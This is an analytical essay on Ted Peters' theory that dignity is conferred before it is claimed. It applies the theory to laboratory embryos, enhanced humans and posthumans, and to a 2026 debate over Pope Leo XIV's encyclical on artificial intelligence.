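# Ted Peters on conferred dignity: embryos, enhanced humans and intelligent machines

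## Peters' account: dignity is conferred first and claimed later

Human dignity is the worth a person has simply as a person, which rules out using them as a mere tool. Modern law usually treats dignity as innate, belonging to every human being by nature, whether or not anyone recognises it. Under Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian in Berkeley, California, argues instead that God and other people first confer dignity on someone by treating them as an end in themselves. That person later claims it and can then assert it against anyone who ignores it.

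Peters was a pastor in Chicago before he became an academic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), he taught systematic theology, the discipline that works Christian doctrines into a connected whole, in Berkeley from 1978 to 2012. Biotechnology drew him into the argument about dignity. From 1998 to 2002 he sat on the ethics advisory board of Geron, a company working on human embryonic stem cells, and the public dispute over these cells led to his book *The Stem Cell Debate* (2007). His early online essay for Counterbalance, also titled *The Stem Cell Debate*, relies mostly on beneficence, the duty to do good, and has no theory of conferral. He develops that theory step by step in *Cells, Souls, and Dignity*, an article for Boston College Law School from 2006–2007, where he asks what people mean by dignity before he asks who has it.

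### Kant's definition and the newborn child

Peters takes his definition of dignity from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Dignity is an unconditional worth that has no equivalent, and whoever has it is an end and never merely a means to something else. Kantians normally take this worth to be independent of what other people do. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, interprets Kantian dignity as depending neither on a person's value to others nor on the esteem others ought to show them. On this view, respect is the correct response to a worth the person already has. Peters instead starts with the act of treating someone as an end, because he thinks this is where people first encounter dignity.

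Peters calls his approach phenomenological, meaning that it begins with how people experience a thing. He argues that we experience dignity as both conferred and intrinsic, and uses the case of a newborn to explain how. The parents welcome the child and give it attention and affection before it has done anything to earn them or has any idea of itself as somebody. As its self-consciousness forms, the child takes in the affection as evidence of its own worth. Eventually it holds that worth as its own and can claim it without its parents' help. An adult who has developed in this way will insist on their rights even when disliked by everyone around them.

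In the example, others confer dignity on a person before the person possesses it. This order explains why dignity seems inborn to people who have long since made it their own, since nobody remembers first receiving it from others.

Peters offers this account of childhood as an observation and cites no research on child development. Even if the psychology is right, it shows only how a child acquires a *sense* of worth, and a child might matter enormously before it feels that it does. Peters moves very quickly from the sense of worth to dignity itself when he writes that the child claims its sense of worth "and individual dignity develops". A defender of innate dignity could accept all his observations about parents and children and reply that the parents were responding to worth the child already had.

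### God as the first giver

Peters holds that God ultimately confers human dignity, and that parents and neighbours pass on what they have themselves received. Love links the two, because Peters defines loving someone as treating them as an end. He finds the decisive case in the incarnation, the Christian teaching that God became a human being in Jesus. There God takes the role of the servant and, in Kant's terms, human beings are the end and God's humiliation is the means. Jesus' attention to beggars, lepers, tax collectors and children is the same act on a smaller scale. For Peters, people who dignify someone in this way take part in God's work, so divine and human conferral do not compete.

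Christoph Schwöbel also traces dignity to a relationship, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dignity*, he means the relationship with God rather than with other humans. He reads the serpent's promise in Genesis as an offer to let humans confer dignity on themselves, which he thinks endangers it. Peters can agree with this warning, because claiming dignity one has already been given is different from conferring it on oneself. But he gives other people a much larger part than Schwöbel does, so he has to address what happens when they withhold dignity, a question that the case of the laboratory embryo will raise.

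Because Peters sees dignity as a gift, he does not base it on any quality in the recipient. He rules out a person's genetic code, capacity for reason, moral achievement and contribution to society. He draws on the Catholic moral theologian Richard Gula, who holds that people keep a sacred dignity as long as God offers them love, "whether in sin or not". Peters also extends to human worth the Lutheran teaching that God accepts people by grace and not on merit. The account is generous, since it gives an infant and a philosopher equal dignity. But it is in tension with his later writing on intelligent machines, where he does look for a quality in the recipient, namely a centred self.

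Peters keeps the doctrine of innate dignity but explains it differently. Courts need the doctrine because a defendant whom nobody loves must be able to appeal to a worth that the rest of society cannot vote away, and Peters grants that it secures this worth better than talk of relationships does. But he argues that individuals can make claims against society only because a community first conferred dignity on them. We treat people as if the dignity we confer were inborn, and this inborn status in turn obliges us to keep conferring it.

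He admits that this is circular. Whether the circle is a vicious one depends, I would have to be a believer to say, on God: take away the divine giver and

 each half leans on the other with nothing beneath them. With God in place, there is a conferral that no human practice has to justify, and the human circle turns inside it. Secular readers get a weaker result. They get a description of how a society keeps up its belief in dignity, and a good practical reason for keeping it up, since Peters thinks the social fabric would tear without it.

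### From Roman rank to every person

Jewish and Christian writers usually ground dignity in the *imago Dei*, the image of God in which God creates human beings, male and female (Genesis 1:26–27). Peters begins there too. The Hebrew word for image, *zelem*, could refer to a statue that stood in a village for an absent king, and the word for the "dominion" that God gives human beings is also a royal term. Genesis thus gives everyone royal status, along with the royal duty to do justice and protect the poor. The German theologian Jürgen Moltmann draws the political conclusion that rule exists for the sake of human beings, not the other way round.

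Peters nevertheless finds the image insufficient by itself. He argues that the Bible also tells of a God who goes looking for people, and that this pursuit gives them the concrete experience of counting for something. He supports the point with a phrase from the Jewish philosopher Abraham Joshua Heschel, "God is pursuing man", and with a verse from Job about God hunting like a lion. The verse is an odd choice, because Job is complaining. Peters offers a better argument in a footnote, where he quotes the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg. Pannenberg writes that the divine likeness made each human life sacrosanct but did not yet give each individual, in their uniqueness, infinite worth for God. That worth came with Jesus' message of a love that goes after the particular person who is lost. Such love singles out an individual in a way that an image shared by all human beings does not.

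Peters' history of dignity follows the same contrast. In ancient Rome, *dignitas* was the public honour due to people of rank, and it separated those who received service from those who gave it. Greek philosophy gave a reason to extend dignity more widely, holding that every human being has *logos*, the capacity to reason, and through it some access to the divine mind. Yet the Stoics could accept that slaves had *logos* without freeing them. In Peters' view, reason from within also needed love from outside, which Christianity brought by treating each person, whatever their station, as an object of God's care. He takes this outline from the theologian Paul Tillich, who held that people become full individuals only by participating in a community. Over the centuries, the Greek and Christian ideas together produced ideals of equality and human rights, which Kant eventually put in secular form.

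Peters calls this a "historical hypothesis", which is about right. His sources for the Christian turn are mostly theologians, and he offers little about law or social practice. Christians also failed the test he sets the Stoics, since slavery outlived the conversion of the Roman Empire by many centuries. His account explains where two ideas came from better than it explains who freed whom, but his argument about conferral needs only the history of the ideas.

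### What "proleptic" adds

Peters thinks that a child has dignity now because someone has already loved the child, but he also thinks that dignity comes from the future. In *Embryonic Persons in the Cloning and Stem Cell Debates* (2003), he calls for an understanding of human dignity that is both relational and "proleptic". Prolepsis is the presence of a promised future ahead of time. For example, when the church lives by the peace and justice of the kingdom of God before that kingdom arrives, it is a partial but real instance of the kingdom.

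The idea depends on Pannenberg, on whom Peters wrote part of his doctoral thesis. In *Proleptic Ethics vs. Stop Sign Ethics*, Peters (2007) summarises Pannenberg as holding that God's future is the reality on which the present depends. Common sense holds instead that the past produces the present and the present produces the future. For Pannenberg, what a thing is remains open until God completes it, whatever it has been so far, and that completion already affects it now.

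To value someone proleptically is to value them in light of what God has promised they will become. Their past and their present abilities give an incomplete picture of them. Parents talk to a newborn as somebody long before it can answer as somebody, and this helps the baby become the person they anticipate. In *Stem Cell Ethics*, Bennett, Lebacqz and Peters describe God doing something similar. They quote Isaiah, whom God called before he was born, and trace dignity to this calling and naming. They therefore treat the soul as a relationship in which God draws a person toward the divine life, not as a substance that someone possesses.

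Grounding dignity in God's promise is different from grounding it in potential. A botanist can find an acorn's potential to become an oak by examining the acorn, but a promise depends on the one who makes it. This protects people whose abilities are slight or failing, because nothing about their condition can cancel what God has promised. But if dignity rests on a promise, examining a being won't reveal whether the promise covers it, and anyone who wants to know where dignity begins or ends must look for some other sign.

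### Proleptic ethics, a method for making choices

Peters also uses "proleptic" to describe a way of doing ethics. He gave his first paper on "proleptic ethics" in 1978, well before the stem cell dispute, but the idea goes back to his student days in Chicago. In the version of *Proleptic Ethics vs. Stop Sign Ethics* that appeared in the *Journal of Lutheran Ethics* in 2008, he recalls a conversation with the theologian Joseph Sittler about Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who pictured evolution as moving toward a final "Omega" point. Sittler suggested beginning with a vision of God's future and shaping present conduct to anticipate it.

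The method starts from a picture of a just, sustainable and healthy society and works back to what people should do now. For any new technology, Peters would have the ethicist ask what is possible, what is desirable, how realistic the desirable future is, which precautions it calls for, and which vision of the future should serve as a guide. The answers lead to "middle axioms", rules more concrete than a universal principle and less detailed than a law. For example, genetic testing could help doctors choose treatments, but it could also let insurers and employers turn away people whose genes suggest they will need expensive care. Peters' axiom is to "maximize genetic information without discrimination".

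Peters criticizes what he calls stop sign ethics, the habit of treating bioethics as a search for what to forbid. He attributes it to Gilbert Meilaender, a fellow Lutheran, among others. This contrast between himself and Meilaender is a little too neat, since Peters has his own precautionary principle and Meilaender, on Peters' own evidence, can see the case for altering inherited genes to prevent disease. Still, they start from different positions, which affects whether the researcher has to justify going ahead or the critic has to justify stopping them.

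Peters' method and his claim about dignity both draw on Pannenberg's theology, but neither implies the other. A secular planner could reason backwards from a preferred future without any view on where human worth comes from. Someone could also believe, as a theologian, that God's promise gives each person dignity and still think that the ethicist's main job is to mark limits. God promises the future that grounds dignity, whereas people choose the future that guides policy and can choose badly. The method also can't be used to determine who has dignity. Peters wants his middle axioms to serve "loving relationships oriented toward human dignity", so anyone who applies them to an embryo or a machine must already know whether its dignity counts.

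## The laboratory embryo

To obtain embryonic stem cells, scientists grow a fertilised egg in a dish for about five days, until it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells with a small cluster inside. They break open the outer layer and culture the cluster, whose cells can turn into any tissue in the body. Peters describes this procedure, which destroys the embryo, in *Framing Stem Cell Arguments*, an essay for the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America. If a blastocyst has the dignity that rules out using someone merely as a means, nobody may do this to it, however many patients might benefit. In *Cells, Souls, and Dignity*, Peters cautiously concludes that a blastocyst does not have this dignity.

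### The Vatican's argument

Peters argues chiefly against the Vatican, because he thinks its case for protecting embryos is the most sophisticated. He reconstructs that case from several church documents, including *Donum Vitae* (1987) and *Evangelium Vitae* (1995). On this view, sperm and egg join to form a unique genome, which marks a new individual. God creates an immortal soul for that individual, and the soul gives it dignity. Researchers therefore may not sacrifice it for anyone else's cure.

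The Vatican does not say exactly when God imparts the soul. Peters sees that the prohibition still holds, because the embryo's unique genome already calls for a soul and so entitles the embryo to the same protection as a person who has one.

Catholic teaching may not rely on the genome as heavily as Peters suggests. Renee Mirkes, a Franciscan sister and bioethicist, defends the embryo without appealing to its genetic uniqueness. *NBAC and Embryo Ethics* (Mirkes, 2001) responds to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which had recommended federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. She argues that a fertilised egg is a complete human organism that directs its own development, and that every human organism is a person. She also quotes the concession in *Donum Vitae* that biological data alone cannot establish the presence of a soul. Peters' biological examples weaken the claim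 about unique genomes far more than they weaken Mirkes's claim about organisms.

### Lost embryos, twins and chimeras

Since the Vatican appeals to what is natural, Peters looks at nature. He writes that a woman's body flushes out 50–80% of naturally fertilised eggs before they attach to the uterus. He cites no study for the figure, and such losses are hard to count because pregnancy tests detect a hormone that reaches the mother's blood only once implantation has begun. If the figure is right and every fertilised egg has a soul, at least half of all ensouled human beings die within days of conception. Peters finds it hard to see God's intentions in that. The Catholic ethicists Benedict Ashley and Kevin O'Rourke suggest that many of the lost eggs were imperfectly fertilised and never ready for a soul. Peters dismisses this as "grasping at metaphysical straws".

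Gary Elkins, a philosopher at Toccoa Falls College in Georgia, addresses this point in *Ethics & Medicine* (2010), replying to *Sacred Cells?* (2008), the book in which Peters, Karen Lebacqz and Gaymon Bennett defend stem cell research to Christians. Elkins notes that miscarriages continue after implantation, so the losses give no reason to draw the line at implantation. His argument can be extended, since for most of history a large share of children died young, and nobody infers that they had no dignity. The losses are a problem for anyone who infers God's will from the usual course of nature, but they are not evidence about the worth of an embryo that dies.

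Twinning is a stronger example. During roughly the first two weeks, an embryo can split into two or more. Peters adds that the parts can recombine, so any of his readers may once have been twins. Identical twins share a genome and are plainly two people, so a unique genome cannot be what makes someone an individual person. Elkins lists genetic uniqueness among his arguments for protecting the embryo, but even he quotes a neurologist who makes an exception for identical twins.

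Peters also concludes that an embryo that could still become two is not yet an individual. Mirkes disagrees. She says that when an amoeba divides, the original continues and a second organism begins, and she thinks an embryo twins in the same way. An animal can also be an individual even if it could be cloned from one of its cells. This argument is persuasive when a few cells break away from a larger embryo, but less so at the two-cell stage, where the halves are alike and calling one the original seems arbitrary. A defender of the embryo could still say that one human organism ended there and two began. That would be a strange kind of death, but it would not show that no organism had been alive before the division.

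Elkins argues from the rarity of twinning. Most embryos never split, scientists do not know why some do, and fertilisation may already determine which ones will. If it does, most embryos could never have become two. But this is a guess, and Mirkes herself notes that experimenters can cause an embryo to split. Elkins' better point is that twinning sometimes happens after implantation, which matters a good deal for Peters' threshold.

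The third example is chimerism, in which two fertilised eggs merge and grow into one person with two genomes. The person may never find out if both embryos were the same sex, but may have intersex traits if one was male and the other female. Peters asks whether God made two souls for this person or one, and thinks the Vatican position "simply unravels at this point". He is right if each new genome gets its own soul, but someone who ties the soul to the organism can answer that one of the two embryos died, or that both did and a third began. Those answers are awkward and nobody could check them, but they are consistent. Peters advises the Vatican to link the soul to the person rather than the genome. Mirkes could accept much of that, but she would say that the person was there from fertilisation.

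### The two-week threshold

Peters himself proposes that protectable dignity belongs to a potential person in relationship with its mother. That relationship starts when the embryo attaches to the wall of the uterus, which he dates to between the twelfth and fourteenth day after conception. In *Framing Stem Cell Arguments* he ties attachment to the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the backbone will form. Once the streak has appeared, an embryo can rarely split. On this timetable the embryo becomes a single individual and enters its first human relationship at about the same time. Peters gives the same dates in *Protecting Embryos in the Vatican, Abortion 2* (2024), a post for the website Patheos.

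Embryologists place implantation earlier than Peters does. A blastocyst usually begins to attach to the lining of the uterus six or seven days after fertilisation and is embedded in it by about day 12. The primitive streak appears at around day 14 or 15, so Peters has merged two events that begin about a week apart.

His conclusion about stem cells still holds after the correction, because researchers take the cells at four to six days, before either event. But the margin is much smaller than he suggests, and the two events no longer coincide. For about a week, an embryo in the womb is attached to its mother and can still become twins. Mirkes describes twinning of this kind shortly before the streak appears. Peters therefore has to decide which event counts. If it is the relationship, dignity begins around day 7 and can belong to something that may yet become two people. If it is individuality,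 the mother's body is not what makes the difference, and an embryo that somehow reached the streak stage in a dish would have as good a claim to dignity as one in a womb. Laboratories avoid that case because, by convention, they do not grow embryos beyond 14 days.

He also overstates what the mother contributes biologically. In a 2004 lecture at Seattle Pacific University, printed that year in the university's magazine as *Is Our DNA Sacred?*, he says that an embryo's genes begin to be expressed only when it attaches to the uterus. According to the bioethicist Edwin Hui, whom Elkins cites, gene expression starts at the four- to eight-cell stage, days before attachment. *Cells, Souls, and Dignity* has a more careful version, in which hormonal signals from the mother set off the gene expression the embryo needs to grow into a child. That is a good reason to think no embryo becomes a child alone.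 But as Mirkes points out, a newborn can't survive alone either, and its dependence doesn't count against it.

Peters has become less sure that day 14 settles anything about abortion. In *Framing Stem Cell Arguments* he rejects the view that moral status grows gradually, and gives a fetus in the womb full dignity "even at relatively early stages of development". In *Abortion access for women's health?* (2024), also for Patheos, he compares limits of 2, 15 and 20 weeks and says he is "just not sure" that 2 weeks is right. He recommends choosing a line that makes some scientific sense and then acting with compassion, without waiting for certainty. Lebacqz, his co-author on *Sacred Cells?*, tells him in *Karen Lebacqz's Christian Viewpoint on Abortion* that looking for such a threshold is "the wrong approach". None of this necessarily weakens his case for stem cell research, which requires only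 that the line fall after the five-day blastocyst stage.

### Dignity for the patients

Peters would confer dignity on people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, diabetes and spinal cord injuries. He argues that society indirectly treats them as ends when it supports research that might help them. The argument is attractive, but it works only if the blastocyst has no dignity. The patients already have dignity, and nobody has to take it from an embryo to give it to them. If the blastocyst had dignity too, the number of patients would be irrelevant, because dignity forbids sacrificing one being to benefit others.

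Peters half acknowledges this. In *Is There a Potential Baby in Every Body Cell?*, written for Counterbalance, he says that the prospect of relieving suffering should decide the matter if nobody can show conclusively that taking the cells violates someone's dignity. That puts the burden of proof on the embryo's defenders, whereas Elkins puts it on the researchers. He notes that *Sacred Cells?* admits to lacking "absolute or apodictic confidence" in the 14-day threshold, and complains that it gives the benefit of the doubt to an unproven technology rather than to the embryo. I think the burden of proof is their real disagreement, and more embryology would not resolve it. Someone who thinks there is even a modest chance that a blastocyst is a person has a strong reason to look for another source of cells.

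Elkins thinks induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming ordinary body cells, would bring the medical benefits without destroying embryos. He also objected in 2010 that embryonic cells had produced no successful therapy. That objection is weaker now that doctors have transplanted cells grown from embryonic lines into patients with Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes, with promising early results, but his moral objection doesn't depend on it.

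The duty to do good does little by itself to settle how stem cell research should proceed. In *Science and Beneficence*, Fitch (2004), a geneticist who answered Peters' Seattle lecture, accepts that duty but wants researchers to investigate adult stem cells vigorously before relying on embryonic ones. She would let work continue on the 19 embryonic cell lines then available through the National Institutes of Health, because the embryos used to make them had already been destroyed. Peters regarded the federal limits on new lines as an obstacle, but Fitch considered them a good example of beneficence.

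### Does anyone discover dignity?

Mirkes's more basic objection is that other people's task is to discover someone's personhood, "not to arbitrarily construct and award it to another". She was attacking the British philosopher Mary Warnock, who held that society must decide who counts as a person, but Peters quotes the passage (with "impute" in place of "award") because he sees that it applies to him. Mirkes fears that if adults decide whom to include, the powerful will make the decision. Daniel Mindling, a Catholic priest, similarly told the Pew Research Center (2008) that an unborn child's dignity is not something its mother bestows and may take away at will.

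Peters concedes that innate dignity has the advantage here, and he admires the moral strength it gives the Vatican. He replies with the circle described earlier, in which people treat the dignity they confer as inborn.

The reply works for a despised adult, such as a prisoner or a beggar, because everyone agrees that such an adult is a person. A rule of treating every person's dignity as inborn therefore covers them, and a society that neglects them breaks its own rule. The reply fails for the embryo because people dispute whether the rule applies to it. Peters can tell a society to keep conferring dignity on everyone it counts as a person, but that gives him no way to tell who should be counted.

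Peters makes God the first giver of dignity, so God might confer it on the laboratory embryo, which would conflict with Peters's conclusion. In *Framing Stem Cell Arguments* he quotes Psalm 139, in which God sees the psalmist's "unformed substance", and says that God establishes a relationship with us "even before we are formed". Elkins uses the same psalm to defend the embryo. If God's call comes that early, the absence of a mother doesn't show that God has withheld it. Peters could answer that the psalmist and Isaiah were looking back after they had been born and lived, and that Scripture contains no promise about a blastocyst that will never be born, but whether it will be born depends on what people do with it.

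### Embryos that nobody will carry

Peters distinguishes stem cell research from abortion because an abortion ends a relationship between a mother and a fetus, and a laboratory embryo has no such relationship. He adds that the embryo can never be born, since nobody will place it in a womb. He concludes that someone can oppose abortion and still support the research.

Whether a laboratory embryo "never" reaches a womb depends on someone's decision. Mirkes discusses Leah Wild, an IVF patient who described seeing photographs of her eight embryos. Two went into her womb, and she referred to the other six as "spares", though she also called the two groups brothers and sisters. On Peters' account, the two that implanted could acquire a dignity that the six lacked, but nothing about the six explains the difference. Mirkes holds that an embryo's nature stays the same whatever other people plan to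 do with it.

An argument in Peters's Counterbalance essay might help him. He points out that if scientists learn to turn any body cell into an embryo, the potential to become a baby will be everywhere, and nobody has a duty to realise all of it. Elkins replies, following the philosophers Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen, that a skin cell becomes a human being only if someone does something to it, whereas an embryo is already developing itself. That is a fair answer about skin cells, but a blastocyst in a dish falls somewhere in between. It directs its own growth but will soon die unless someone freezes it or puts it in a womb.

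Therapeutic cloning makes the problem more acute. As Peters explained in Seattle, scientists would put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an emptied egg, let the embryo grow for about five days and take stem cells that match the patient, with no intention of ever implanting the embryo. Randy Maddox, a Wesleyan theologian who replied to the lecture, thought Peters had avoided the difference between using embryos already due for destruction and creating them for their cells. In *Clarifying Christian Concerns*, Maddox (2004) also asked where all the eggs would come from, and feared that a market in them would exploit poor women. Peters does raise the question of eggs in *Framing Stem Cell Arguments*. Creating embryos for their cells is a more serious problem for his position than Maddox says. If dignity depends on a relationship, people who create an embryo can ensure that it has no dignity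 to violate by deciding beforehand never to form a relationship with it.

Maddox adds that many Christians count embryos in the laboratory among "the least of these", the people whom Jesus told his followers to look after. Peters' favourite evidence works against him here. He says that Jesus conferred dignity on people whom others had passed over, so an embryo's being passed over looks like a reason to confer dignity on it. Peters also imagines a Vatican theologian who says that society should grant the unborn the gift of life in order to dignify tomorrow's children, but he never directly answers the theologian's argument.

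Catholic teaching has its own difficulty with frozen embryos, because the Vatican insists on their dignity but discourages one of the few acts that could give them a life. The Catholic Health Association reports that the Vatican's *Dignitas Personae* (2008) rejects giving them to infertile couples as a treatment for infertility, and that Catholic scholars disagree about whether this rules out adopting them.

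Peters' best defence is that the blastocyst is not yet anyone, so nobody is being denied a relationship. An abandoned newborn has been wronged because there is already a child to welcome, but on this view a blastocyst that could still become two people is not yet a child whom anyone has abandoned. The defence is respectable, and Mirkes names several Catholic theologians who also date personhood from about day 14. But it rests on a fact about the embryo itself, its lack of individuality, so it would be no stronger or weaker if dignity were innate.

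## Enhanced humans and posthumans

Peters' view of dignity is easier to apply to cloned or gene-edited children than to embryos. If dignity does not come from the genome, copying or editing a genome can't take it away. A cloned child would share its genes with an older person, much as identical twins share theirs, and would be just as separate a person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. On Peters' account, these girls have the same dignity as any other child, however reckless the experiment was. Defenders of innate dignity reach the same conclusion more directly, since a cloned or edited child is plainly a human being.

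The parents are a bigger worry. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters (2022) warns that genetic enhancement could bring back eugenics through the choices of individual families. He takes his remedy from the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who wants parents to accept children as gifts and not as products of their own ambition. This fits Peters' story of the newborn and its parents' unearned affection. Parents who have paid to enhance a child's abilities may love the child only if those abilities appear. Such a child would still have dignity, because God's love doesn't depend on the parents' satisfaction, but the child might find that dignity harder to claim.

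### Boarding the train and getting off

Peters uses the bioethicist Eric Juengst's standard definition of enhancement as an intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what good health requires. He does not object to enhancement in principle, but in 2007 he had reservations about enhancements that would lead beyond human personhood, which is roughly what transhumanists hope for. They want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and the more ambitious look forward to posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them but no longer human in form or abilities.

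By 2022 Peters had turned the reservation into advice that Christian theologians "board the transhumanist train" and get off when it approaches danger. In a note he quotes the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, who had already called herself warier than Peters of the slide from enhancement into transhumanism.

In the 2022 article, the danger Peters sees is mostly that people will misjudge what is worth having. Transhumanists prize intelligence, whereas Peters thinks love is the higher good and that a much more intelligent being would still be morally ambiguous. His marks of intelligence range from an interior separated from the outside world by a membrane, which a single cell has, to self-reflection and sound judgment. None of these guarantees compassion. For Peters, more intelligence therefore doesn't bring anyone closer to God, and people who expect it to are mistaking something useful for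 something ultimate.

That is a sensible warning about what to hope for, but it has little bearing on who has dignity. Peters denies that moral achievement earns dignity, so he can't withhold it from a brilliant posthuman for being cold, any more than he can from the many cold people who already have it.

### Bostrom's two kinds of dignity

The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of dignity, as Peters summarises in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026). "Dignity as a quality" is an excellence that some people have and others lack, and technology could in principle increase it. The other kind, *Menschenwürde* in German, belongs to all persons equally.

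Suppose Ana has an ordinary memory and panics under pressure, while her sister Ruth has had treatments that give her nearly perfect recall and complete composure. If composure and mental power count among the relevant excellences, Ruth has more dignity as a quality than Ana, and another treatment could give her more still. If this kind of dignity were used to decide which sister should get a donated kidney, there would be a reason to choose Ruth. Equal dignity provides no such reason. It forbids using either sister merely as a means, and the prohibition is equally strong for both. Kant defines dignity as a worth that has no equivalent, so it isn't an amount that one person could have more of than another.

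Dignity as a quality, which comes in degrees, can coexist with the dignity that everyone has equally. A judge can admire one defendant's composure and still owe both defendants the same fair trial. Peters says that Bostrom rejects universal dignity, but the passage he quotes doesn't support this. In it, Bostrom imagines a technological utopia and wonders whether dignity as a quality would become "meaningless or otiose" there. Peters takes this to mean that everybody in utopia would deserve dignity for some maximised excellence, so nobody would need the doctrine of innate dignity. He asks whether he has understood Bostrom correctly, but he hasn't, because Bostrom's question is only about dignity as a quality. In the 2008 essay that Peters is discussing, Bostrom answers that this kind of dignity might matter more in a posthuman world. In an earlier paper, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005),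 he argued that human and posthuman dignity are compatible.

Peters has a better argument in his own history of dignity. Roman *dignitas* was also graded, and a society that got used to measuring enhanced excellence might drift back to something similar, whatever Bostrom intended. This prediction about how people behave could be right even though Peters has misread Bostrom's essay.

### The pope's side of the debate

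In 2026 Peters invited colleagues to debate these questions in his online newsletter, in a series titled "Should we confer dignity on the superintelligent posthuman?" Contributors argue for or against the proposition that global society should support advancing AI to enhance humanity "and even generating a posthuman species". Peters or another guest then replies.

The proposition concerns policy, whether to create posthumans, while the title concerns their status if they exist. Someone can oppose creating posthumans and still accept that they would have dignity, as most opponents of human cloning would accept that a cloned child has dignity. The series tends to treat the two questions as one, which makes it harder to work out what Peters thinks about either.

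Pope Leo XIV takes the opposite position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, on artificial intelligence. According to Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he signed it, his first encyclical, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Leo writes that people have a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". He accepts technology that serves a human-centred and relational way of life, but condemns an outlook that "devalues human limits" and promises salvation through technology alone.

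Peters opened the series with Leo's encyclical, and in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater* (2026) he sums up its position in his own words: "No dignity transfer from us to them!" "Transfer" is a strange word for him to choose, because on his account parents who confer dignity on a child have no less of it afterwards. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026) he similarly asks whether humans might have to "surrender" their own claim to dignity to a superior intelligence. If dignity is a gift as he describes, recognising a posthuman's dignity would not reduce that of humans.

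Humans could still lose out in practice, because innate dignity as Peters explains it needs a community that keeps conferring it. Posthumans' opinion of us might therefore matter as much as our opinion of them. If posthumans came to run the community and cared mainly about excellence, nobody with power might treat unenhanced people as ends in themselves. God would still value them, but they would have lost the protection that Peters admires in the doctrine of innate dignity.

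This may be why Peters welcomes the encyclical so warmly. In a commentary for AI and Faith, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he calls the universal protection of dignity, together with a vision of the common good, the right starting point for rules on AI. He also praises Leo for following the example of *Evangelium Vitae*, one of the documents whose case for the embryo he had disputed for years. His praise is consistent with that dispute, which was over whether the doctrine covers a blastocyst.

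### Remaining human or becoming something else

The theologian Ilia Delio, writing in the National Catholic Reporter in June 2026, thinks the whole problem with Leo's encyclical is the word "remain", which she takes to imply that human nature is already complete and only needs guarding. She thinks humanity is still evolving and prefers the verb "become". Following Teilhard de Chardin, she distinguishes using technology to escape the individual body, which she calls transhumanism, from using it to deepen humanity into a shared and more loving consciousness, which she calls ultrahumanism. She agrees with Leo that human limits are a medium of love and that persons are more than their data and performance, but she rejects his picture of a God who stands outside and confers a fixed essence on human beings.

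Peters's position falls awkwardly between those of Delio and Pope Leo. He shares Delio's view that the future will settle what human beings are, but he also holds that dignity comes to people from outside themselves, the claim she objects to in Leo. He could answer her well by saying that a gift from outside need not be a fixed essence, because God may confer worth on a creature who is still unfinished. In the ninth episode he says instead that her view ought to comfort the pope, since the ultrahuman will carry today's dignity forward into a cosmic whole.

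Peters's response to Delio is surprisingly relaxed, given that he had followed Pannenberg on the infinite worth of each individual. Delio hopes for a consciousness that realises, in Peters's description, "the unity of all things", and such a consciousness could diminish particular persons. Delio says that the process makes people more personal, and perhaps it would, but Peters has more reason than most to ask her how.

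Carolina Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist who works on technology and theology, supports the proposition with qualifications. She lists harms that Leo associates with AI, including exploitation, inequality and disinformation, but notes that people dehumanised one another long before computer programs existed. She blames a failure of relationship, which she thinks human-centred thinking makes worse. She argues that such thinking has contributed to the environmental crisis by reserving intrinsic value for humans, so she doubts that more of it would help. Drawing on Bostrom's idea of dignity as a quality, she suggests that programmers and users might give AI a limited respect, which she says is "clearly not the same dignity we ascribe to humans". She also doesn't expect enhancement to solve humanity's basic problems, which she attributes to a lack of empathy and love.

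Peters replies that she, Delio and Bostrom all reject innate and universal human dignity. This overstates her position. She objects to confining dignity to persons, and one can extend a lesser kind of respect to forests or software without diminishing Ana's dignity. But if human dignity doesn't rest on humans' special place in nature, she needs to say what it does rest on, and her appeal to *agape*, or self-giving love, only begins to do so. Peters could have helped her, because in his theory love confers dignity without requiring anyone to outrank anyone else.

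His conclusion is more cautious than any of this theory. He writes that he "would not want to risk surrendering human dignity for each individual person", even if the metaphysics beneath it is being superseded. He hesitates to squander an inherited reverence for personal dignity on "a transhumanist FanDuel bet" (FanDuel is an American betting company) until there is some assurance that human persons won't get lost among competing qualities. His refusal to give up equal dignity for humans doesn't settle whether posthumans should have dignity as well.

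### Mercer's case for posthuman persons

Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion at East Carolina University, takes up that separate matter in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026). He starts from the image of God and holds that people have dignity because God values them, whatever their intelligence or usefulness. He accepts that embodied human beings have a unique worth before God. He distinguishes this from the claim that only beings with our present form of personhood could matter morally or spiritually, which he suspects comes from pride.

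Mercer gives two reasons for staying open to posthumans. First, Paul's letters promise a resurrection in which believers receive an imperishable "spiritual body", so Christians already expect a radical change that leaves each person the same person. Second, theologians who study the possibility of intelligent life on other planets have found that they can accept it without lowering human worth, and Mercer suggests they can be as generous to posthumans. The second argument should carry weight with Peters, who co-edited *Astrotheology* (2018), a book on theology and extraterrestrial life. Mercer cites Peters' account of conferred dignity in support.

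Peters replies briefly, praising Mercer for welcoming useful technology and for warning that it will not save anyone from sin. When he writes that "Calvin Mercer is right about this", he is referring to technological salvation. He doesn't address Mercer's claim that theology should be slow to deny posthumans their personhood, or comment on how Mercer uses Peters' theory, so his reply neither endorses nor rejects posthuman dignity.

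### Grounds for keeping posthumans out

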